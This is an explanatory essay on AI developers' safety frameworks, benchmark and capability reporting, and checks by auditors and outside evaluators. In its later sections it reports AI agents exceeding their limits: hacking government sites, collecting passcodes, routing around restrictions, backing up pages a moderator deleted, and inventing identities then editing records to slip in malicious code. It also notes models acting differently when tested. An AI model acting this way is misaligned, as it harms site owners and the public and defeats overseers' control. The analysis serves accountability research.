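Suppose a promise brings a developer $5 million in goodwill, and there is a 30% chance the developer will break it. If the fine for breaking it is $1 million, the expected cost is $0.3 million, so the promise is still worth making. If the fine is $20 million, the expected cost is $6 million, and the developer won't make the promise. Another developer with only a 5% chance of breaking the same promise has an expected cost of $1 million and will still make it. Higher fines therefore deter the least reliable promises first, which makes the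 remaining ones more believable. However, the promises developers are least sure of keeping probably include the ones regulators want most, such as a promise to stop work on a model that becomes too dangerous.

Developers have weakened their promises, but fear of California's SB 53 doesn't seem to be the main reason. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, five months before the governor signed the law. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a High-risk model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the same revision as bringing "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a company can require better safeguards and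 still allow more dangerous releases.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, had amounted to a promise to pause development if the company couldn't keep risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The new version also turned protection against theft of the model by foreign governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added two publications, a list of non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

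Anthropic's main stated reason was that if it paused alone, it would fall behind less careful developers. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic did not mention fines in these explanations, and it had supported SB 53 in the legislature. But companies seldom say publicly when they are limiting their legal exposure, and the change came less than two months after the law took effect.

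Williams and Freund were at first critical of Anthropic's policy change but came to view it more favourably. The old policy would have let Anthropic relax its safeguards if rivals didn't match them, and they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They think an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They still worry that other developers will drop their own pause commitments without publishing anything extra in return. The new reports still largely depend on Anthropic's own account of itself, and an outside reviewer sees them only in narrow circumstances.

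Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two safety frameworks, which is the most direct sign that legal liability shapes these documents. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a Frontier Governance Framework, which covers "specific regulatory obligations", while its Preparedness Framework keeps the practices that go beyond the law. Separate documents may just be convenient for regulators, but they may also allow a company to argue that it is legally bound only by the more modest one. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both.

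California's SB 53 lets large developers weaken their safety frameworks if they disclose the change. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which leaves time to release a model under the looser rules before outsiders know about them. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, from testing thresholds to internal governance, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. The founder of the Midas Project called the alleged breach embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is."

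A company can also promise less by using vague wording. In July 2026, OpenAI's framework still contained a strong promise to "halt further development" of a model at the "Critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face breach, several safety advocates argued that OpenAI's models had reached that level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI didn't directly say whether they had. Even the Midas Project's founder conceded that the definition of "Critical" left room for dispute. It requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have been severe enough to count.

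Anthropic's second reason for abandoning its pause promise also applies here. If a developer must stop work when its model crosses a threshold, it has a strong incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

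## Reporting what a model can do

Developers usually choose, run and report the tests used to judge whether their model has crossed a danger threshold. A high score on a coding test attracts customers, while a high score on a hacking test can trigger costly safeguards, a delayed release or new regulation. Developers therefore have reason to test coding more thoroughly than hacking, although the two skills overlap a great deal.

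Developers sometimes disclose dangerous abilities. On 1 September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). But OpenAI had admitted six weeks earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so a low rating would have been hard to defend. Customers can also take a "critical" rating as a sign that the model is very good.

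### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that shows users answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It converts the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that some developers tested many private versions of a model and published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

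Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose that 27 versions each have a true rating of 1200, and that the limited number of votes gives each measured rating a standard error of 10 points. The highest measured rating will be about 1220 on average, with the extra 20 points due to chance.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

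Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so their scores were not meaningfully different. That is true, but a developer that publishes the higher of two such scores still benefits from chance. Arena's criticism of the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and Arena pointed out that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. However, a launch announcement quotes the score before most of those votes are cast.

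Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and Arena has its own reputation to defend. Part of the gain from testing different versions is real, because the developer may release a better model as a result.

Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. This reduces the effect of luck but doesn't reveal the scores that developers withheld. The software developer Simon Willison had complained that Arena ignored this point in its first reply, and that the missing scores would help outsiders judge how good a company is at building models.

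The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on the leaderboard was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and it differed from the version Meta released. The experimental version reached second place, and the released version later ranked 32nd. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models).

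### Choosing the benchmark and the settings

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. Customers therefore often can't compare two companies' headline results. The count covers announcements and blog posts but not the longer technical reports, where a developer may have published less flattering scores.

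A missing score can have an innocent explanation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU and MATH-500, two older tests on which the best models now do so well that the results barely distinguish them. But developers may also drop a test to save money or to position a model in the market.

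*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests into one scale of ability, provides the best evidence against widespread gaming. Models looked 0.12 units better on benchmarks that major developers had publicized than on others, a gap that equals about a fifth of a year's progress and could be due to chance. The comparison used only 19 benchmarks, though, so it could easily miss a modest effect. It also counted a benchmark as publicized if any of eight developers had ever reported a score on it, so it couldn't detect a single company leaving out its own bad results.

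Developers also choose how to run each test, including the instructions, the time limit and the method of marking. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that standardising nine such settings across cybersecurity benchmarks moved nine of the ten models by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

Scores vary even when nobody changes the settings. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one test of 95 tasks 23 times with an identical set-up. The scores averaged 69.4% but ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks. A developer could truthfully report the best run to investors and the worst to a regulator.

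In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI, which built the test, tried the released version of o3 in April 2025, it got about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version in December and had probably given it more computing time. Both scores may therefore have been accurate, but customers could buy only the version that scored about 10%.

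### How a weak test produces a low score

Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". It can mean giving the model software tools, letting it work for longer, allowing several attempts, or undoing the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A developer that skips this work gets a lower score without writing anything false.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a larger budget matters by giving models far more tokens than developers and researchers usually allow. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

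| Test | Usual token budget | Larger token budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, the scores of all ten models were still rising at the largest budget, 50 million tokens. A hacking score from a smaller budget is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how far it is below the maximum. Newer models also made better use of large budgets, so a developer that keeps using the same small budget will increasingly understate what its models can do.

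The number of attempts matters as much as the budget. Suppose that a developer promises extra safeguards for any model with at least a 50% chance of breaking into a test network, and that its new model succeeds in 10% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success | Extra safeguards? |
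|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No |
| 5 | 41% | No |
| 6 | 47% | No |
| 7 | 52% | Yes |
| 10 | 65% | Yes |
| 20 | 88% | Yes |

By allowing six attempts instead of seven, the developer avoids the safeguards, and nothing about the model has changed.

The right number of attempts to allow a model in a test depends on the danger being tested. A hacker can try hundreds of times and knows at once when an attack has worked. Someone following a model's instructions for making a pathogen may not be able to tell which of ten answers is correct. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated attempts raised scores by 25 points if the model was told whether each answer was right and by 9 points if it wasn't. A developer could reasonably allow many attempts in a hacking test and few in a biology test, but it could also use the same reasoning to justify whichever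 number gave the lower score.

Even a reader who knows the number of attempts may be unable to interpret the result. Two models might each solve 10 of 100 tasks when allowed one attempt at each. If the first has a 10% chance on every task, it would solve about 65 with ten attempts at each. If the second always solves the same ten tasks and never the others, it would still solve ten. The published score is 10% for both, and only repeated runs would show which model is more dangerous.

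A result of zero successes is even less informative. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row and a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, so a developer that reports "no successes in five attempts" hasn't ruled out a 10% success rate. The developer could have stopped at five out of carelessness, to save money, or strategically, because it suspected that the sixth attempt might succeed.

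### Volkswagen's test results

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how far a test result can differ from ordinary performance. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold cars in the United States with software that recognized official emissions tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test, but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

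Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. When they published their results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

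In both cases, the regulator wants to know how a product performs in use but sees how it performs in tests, and the company understands the test conditions best. But Volkswagen had to cheat with secret software because the government set the test procedure. AI developers mostly write their own procedures, so they can get a low score just by choosing a short time limit.

Proving intent would therefore be harder with AI. Volkswagen's engineers left behind code that had no honest purpose, whereas a small token budget has the obvious honest purpose of saving money. An investigator would need to find that the company knew a stronger test would give a higher score, for example because its sales team had already demonstrated the ability to a customer.

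AI models are also harder to check independently than cars. Outsiders could buy a Volkswagen and measure its emissions on the road, but they often can't obtain an unreleased AI model, and the safeguards on a released one may hide what it could do without them. An emissions test also measures the pollution itself, while a hacking score only helps to predict what someone might do with the model.

Models may also recognize tests and behave differently in them, which limits even an honest developer's report.

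### What model reports leave out

Developers usually publish a report, often called a system card or model card, with each major model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a published standard for describing chemical and biological tests. It covers these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reports were probably worse.

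Of the standard's 23 criteria, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report, and seven were met by none. In particular, no report fully described how the developer had tried to draw out the model's ability, so readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. No report specified what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, which lets a developer explain away almost any score.

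The o3 report shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model had to choose one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's creators later used a harder version in which the model had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the first version may have been too easy to separate the models. They don't accuse OpenAI of hiding the difference, and the test's creators recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report.

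Google's report left out human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

Companies published some reports late and others not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. At the end of June, it issued the report that Reed and colleagues studied. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card in August. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI made that classification itself, though it may have been fair, since the company already had stronger models.

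California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, but sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A developer could therefore call an early release a test and publish its report later, although that claim would get weaker as the number of testers grew.

Developers can also change the threshold instead of the score. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, so a model's skill at manipulating people could no longer trigger the framework's safeguards. Thresholds sometimes need to change because models outgrow the tests. In its report on Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff to judge whether the model could replace a junior researcher. The staff knew the model well, but they worked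 for a company that would have faced stricter requirements if they had said yes.

The order of events is the most useful evidence about a changed threshold. If a developer raises its limit from 50% to 70% and then tests a model that scores 55%, it may have learned that the old test was too easy. If it raises the limit after seeing the 55%, readers should be much more suspicious. They can tell which happened only if the developer dates both the change and the test. Reporting the result under the old limit also helps.

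### Keeping a capability secret for security reasons

Some honest reports have to leave out what a model can do. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the American government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

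There is a strong reason to withhold the methods. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so an ordinary software update can't fix them, and organisations have to switch to different cryptography. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic has also published similar research when it was safe to do so. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing harmless findings and withholding harmful ones is what a cautious company would do.

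The case for withholding the dates is less clear. The dates might reveal which model made the discovery, and so how much computing power a rival would need to repeat it. But without them, outsiders can't check the companies' statement that they "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government. The dates could also matter to investors. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption had rattled markets before the government and the companies issued coordinated statements.

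Secrecy can also make overclaiming easier, because a developer could announce that its model had made a discovery too dangerous to describe and customers would have no way to check. In this case the companies point to a government announcement of 2 December that they say refers to their discoveries, so they are very unlikely to have invented the claim. A regulator should treat an unconfirmed claim of this kind as advertising.

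A regulator can tell caution from concealment by asking who has seen the full information. A cautious company has no reason to keep the details from every official with the clearance and skill to assess them, but a company hiding a problem does. The standard Reed and colleagues used applies the same idea to published reports, since a developer that omits sensitive details can still get credit if a third party vouches for them. But a company that has told one agency hasn't necessarily told the others. The companies reported to the federal government, and their statement doesn't mention the state offices that receive reports under the new AI laws.

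The regulator can also check whether the stated reason for each omission justifies it. The danger of helping attackers justifies withholding a method of attack, but it wouldn't normally justify withholding the number of attempts in a test or the date a company told the government. If a company omits mostly embarrassing facts, security is probably not the real reason. The cryptographic findings don't fit that pattern, because they show that the models are extremely capable, and the companies could have gained publicity by describing the findings in detail.

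A company can make its secrecy easier to check later by writing a full account now and publishing only the account's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. When the danger has passed, the company releases the account, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed. This wouldn't prove that the original account was complete, and the company would need a fingerprinting method that its own discoveries hadn't weakened.

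The regulator should also ask when the secrecy will end. Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw often give the manufacturer about 90 days to fix it before they publish. Replacing cryptography across the internet will take years, and some organisations will be very late, so a company could cite the slowest of them as a reason to stay silent indefinitely. A fixed review date would at least require the company to give its reasons again.

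## Checking reports with auditors, outside data and whistleblowers

A regulator can ask a company why it left something out of a report, but only someone who has seen the facts can check the answer. Auditors can inspect the company from inside, outsiders can compare its reports with evidence the company doesn't control, and employees often already know what was left out. Most of the evidence on how well these checks work comes from pollution control and corporate fraud, because the checks for AI are mostly less than a year old.

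### Auditors in Gujarat

A company that hires its own auditor can also replace it, so the auditor has a reason to please the company. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests how much this matters in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 Gujarat's high-polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit. At the plants in the experiment, a private firm visited three times a year to measure pollutants in water and smoke. The regulator could ban an auditor for a false report, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

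The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed the audit in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
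4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants hired their own auditors as before. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at plants in both groups, which showed how far each auditor's figures were from the real ones.

| Share of pollution readings | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
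|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to the repeat reading | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, 44% of readings actually broke the limit, and auditors hid about two thirds of these violations. Under the new system, they hid about one in seven violations.

The false readings clustered just below the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors hired by the plants reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range and 59% exceeded the limit. A result that just passes probably attracts less attention than an excellent one. Assigned auditors still reported 39% of readings in that range, compared with 14% of the repeat readings, so the reform reduced false reporting but did not end it.

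Clustering alone wouldn't have proved that the reports were false, as the dispute over companies with small profits shows. Plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. The repeat readings ruled out both explanations by showing that real emissions didn't cluster below the limit.

Better auditors don't explain the result either. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant they were assigned to than at a plant that had hired them.

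About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations and had cut off the water or power of about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. Accurate audits probably reduced pollution because plants already feared these penalties. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

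Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't tell which mattered most. Reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. The reform didn't lead more plants to file audits. It changed auditors' incentives, which doesn't affect plants that have no auditor, and about 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system.

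### Outside evaluators at AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, the nonprofit that helped review the Hugging Face breach, access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six people have this access and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or rivals. Evaluators therefore see the material and publish their conclusions. The update adds that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

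According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company made similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Illinois will require its large developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who may redact | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, for any non-public information | METR |
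| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI, for confidential information | The assessors, though OpenAI can request delays |
| Illinois audits | The developer | The developer | The developer |

Evaluators and auditors also differ in who pays them. METR is funded mostly by donations and has said that it doesn't charge AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. An Illinois developer will pay its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture partners with Anthropic to sell services built on Anthropic's models. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to keep working there, so it has some reason not to offend the company.

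Redaction has already limited what the public can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers," which is believable, since rivals would like to know which methods work. But readers have to trust METR's account of how the evidence supports the conclusions, and METR found that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways.

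METR did negotiate one useful protection, the right to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depends on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of a company's own redacted framework have to rely on the company to describe what is missing, but METR has less reason to hide it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators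 place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

Revocation is the most serious concern. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could say so publicly, and the embarrassment would discourage Anthropic from doing it. Anthropic would be least embarrassed if it could blame the break on a security lapse or let the agreement expire quietly. The social ties are harder to avoid, because few people can evaluate these models and many of them have worked together.

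That shortage also makes random assignment difficult. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while the two AI companies already use the same evaluator, METR. A state could still charge each large developer a flat fee and pay the evaluators itself, so that an evaluator's income would not depend on its findings.

Gujarat's repeat checks would be easier to copy. Each reading there had a 20% chance of being repeated, so an auditor who falsified ten had an 89% chance that at least one would be repeated. A second team could likewise rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests. Capability results depend heavily on test settings, so the second team would need the same tools, time limit and number of attempts, or an honest difference would look like fraud. Judgments about a company's safety culture cannot be rerun this way.

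Two California bills from 2025 approached the problem differently, and neither had become law by the end of that year. SB 813, as first written, would have let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models, and a certified developer would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Developers could have chosen their certifier, so one known to be lenient might have won the most customers. The state could have withdrawn its approval, but Gujarat's regulator had a similar power over auditors, and they still hid most violations. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with a state agency that also collected complaints about them. A public record of complaints might help honest auditors build a reputation, although the companies that hire auditors may not want a strict one.

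### Comparing reports with other measurements

A regulator without inspectors on site can still check a company's figures against data the company doesn't control. American plants estimate their own releases of toxic chemicals for a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, while the Environmental Protection Agency runs separate air monitors. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the two and found that monitor readings didn't always match the large drops in emissions that plants had reported. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from businesses that don't report to the register, so a mismatch for one chemical doesn't prove that anyone lied.

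They also looked at first digits. In many sets of numbers that range over several orders of magnitude, the share beginning with the digit d is close to

log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

which is 30.1% for 1 and only 4.6% for 9. This is Benford's law. A quantity that grows steadily has to double to get from 100 to 200 but needs only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer beginning with a 1. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly. For lead and nitric acid, two closely regulated chemicals, De Marchi and Hamilton found that the monitor readings followed the expected pattern but the plants' reports didn't.

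Rounding and rough estimates can also break the pattern, so the test is better for choosing whom to inspect than for proving fraud. It also needs many numbers. Suppose a company invents its figures and only 20% of them begin with 1. In a set of 1,000 figures, 200 would begin with 1 instead of the expected 301, a gap of about seven standard deviations. In a set of 50, the count would be 10 instead of 15, which could easily be chance. Incident reports will contain far too few numbers for the test, but a developer's logs of test scores or agent sessions might contain enough.

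Inspectors can test self-reports more directly. *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Regulations* (Telle, 2013) describes a small randomised experiment with Norway's environmental regulator. Inspectors found more violations on site visits than firms reported in self-audits. Telling firms that inspections would become more frequent had no effect on compliance, but inspecting them improved it substantially afterwards. The reporting section of California's SB 53 doesn't provide for such visits.

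### Traces that agents leave in public

When an AI model misbehaves inside a company's network, the company's own logs record it, but once the model reaches the internet, other people's computers also keep records.

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts on a small German volunteer wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were working on web-search tasks and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. According to Willison's timeline, they began posting on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed and cleaned up the spam on 2 June. The agents later made about 13,000 edits in a week and created backup copies when they saw the moderator deleting pages. Activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down.

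Von Arx and colleagues believe that OpenAI discovered the board at the time and told nobody. The sudden stop fits that, but the evaluation finishing would also explain it. The wiki was probably separate from the message system that agents used in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's July statements about the attack could have been accurate without revealing the wiki.

Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers then linked the agents to 12 more websites. It also reports that one researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found the agents collecting other people's exposed passcodes and using some to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site, though the data were meant to be public. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites and that concern was growing about how little the laboratories had disclosed.

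Agents that couldn't reach a site directly used urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address on request and can publish the result, as a relay. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, published by the nonprofit Transluce, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used the service's records to trace this activity back to 6 March 2026, at least two months before any previously reported incident. On that day, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested them directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a small program into a web address.

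Agents on ordinary data-gathering tasks also tried to hack three providers of public data, including an Australian government health agency. Cable and colleagues found no sign that any attempt through urlquery.net succeeded, but the public records are incomplete. By comparing targets, methods and timing, they linked two of the three attempts to the agents on the German wiki, which OpenAI had confirmed were its own. The records also show simpler requests for the same kinds of data in November 2025, but the researchers are less sure that the same agents made them.

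Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had entered several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two more failed hacking attempts, against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive, which the researchers had found using a Portuguese web archive. Agents had also probed the sites of state agencies in California, Illinois and New York, the three states with frontier AI reporting laws. The researchers found no case in which agents had obtained anything that wasn't public, so these events would probably not have had to be reported under any of the three laws.

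Public records often aren't enough to identify the company responsible. Several reports in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* list the model and operator as unknown. Another found models from MiniMax, Zhipu and xAI trying to get past website restrictions during benchmark tests, but anyone with access to those models could have been running the tests. An agent's own claim about its maker is weak evidence, since a prankster could have written it.

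Outside researchers are also easier to avoid once a company knows where they look. A developer that wanted to hide its agents' activity could block urlquery.net and leave other routes open, which would make the public record look better without changing the behaviour. Transluce will see more in its new role as one of OpenAI's assessors, but it will have to keep some of that confidential. When it reports nothing, readers may find it harder to tell whether it looked and found nothing or can't say what it found.

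These investigations could eventually provide the second list that researchers need to estimate how many incidents are missing, as they did for workplace injuries. The estimate would be too low if both lists mostly included escapes that reached well-known websites and missed those that stayed inside the company.

### Government testers and incident databases

The UK AI Security Institute's account of unsanctioned behaviour in its own tests is unusually informative because it gives the number of runs for each model. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. The institute was the only source in Lemieux and Abouzeid's study that reported how often the models had the opportunity to misbehave.

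In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code, and edited its earlier activity when someone challenged it. The institute had left internet access on and turned off the developers' safeguards, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. It also disclosed that it had misconfigured some of its instructions. A government tester can also be embarrassed by what it reports, but it has no sales of the model to protect.

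Most of the record still comes from developers. Ten of the 16 entries in Lemieux and Abouzeid's table of incidents rely on what developers published, supplemented in one case by press coverage. OpenAI warns against using its reports to judge how often misalignment occurs.

Public databases collect incidents from many sources, mainly the news. The best known are the nonprofit-run AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) compares the AI Incident Database with California's mandatory crash reports for self-driving cars. The database held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with none in more than half of those months. California alone had received more than 700 collision reports by then, many for scrapes too minor for newspapers to cover. The database's reports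 came an average of 170 days after the event.

News coverage also favours some kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues note that the databases include too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread ones. An incident inside a company isn't news until somebody reveals it, so a database may record the date of disclosure instead of the date it happened. For example, the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* dates Claude Opus 4.7's break-in at a real company to 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed it. A chart based on such dates would show a rise in incidents when companies were only becoming more open.

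Automation introduces a different kind of error. The OECD's monitor uses AI to summarise and classify news articles, and one of its entries, *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), covers a Google report about many attacks over two years. A count of entries would give that report the same weight as a single faulty chatbot answer.

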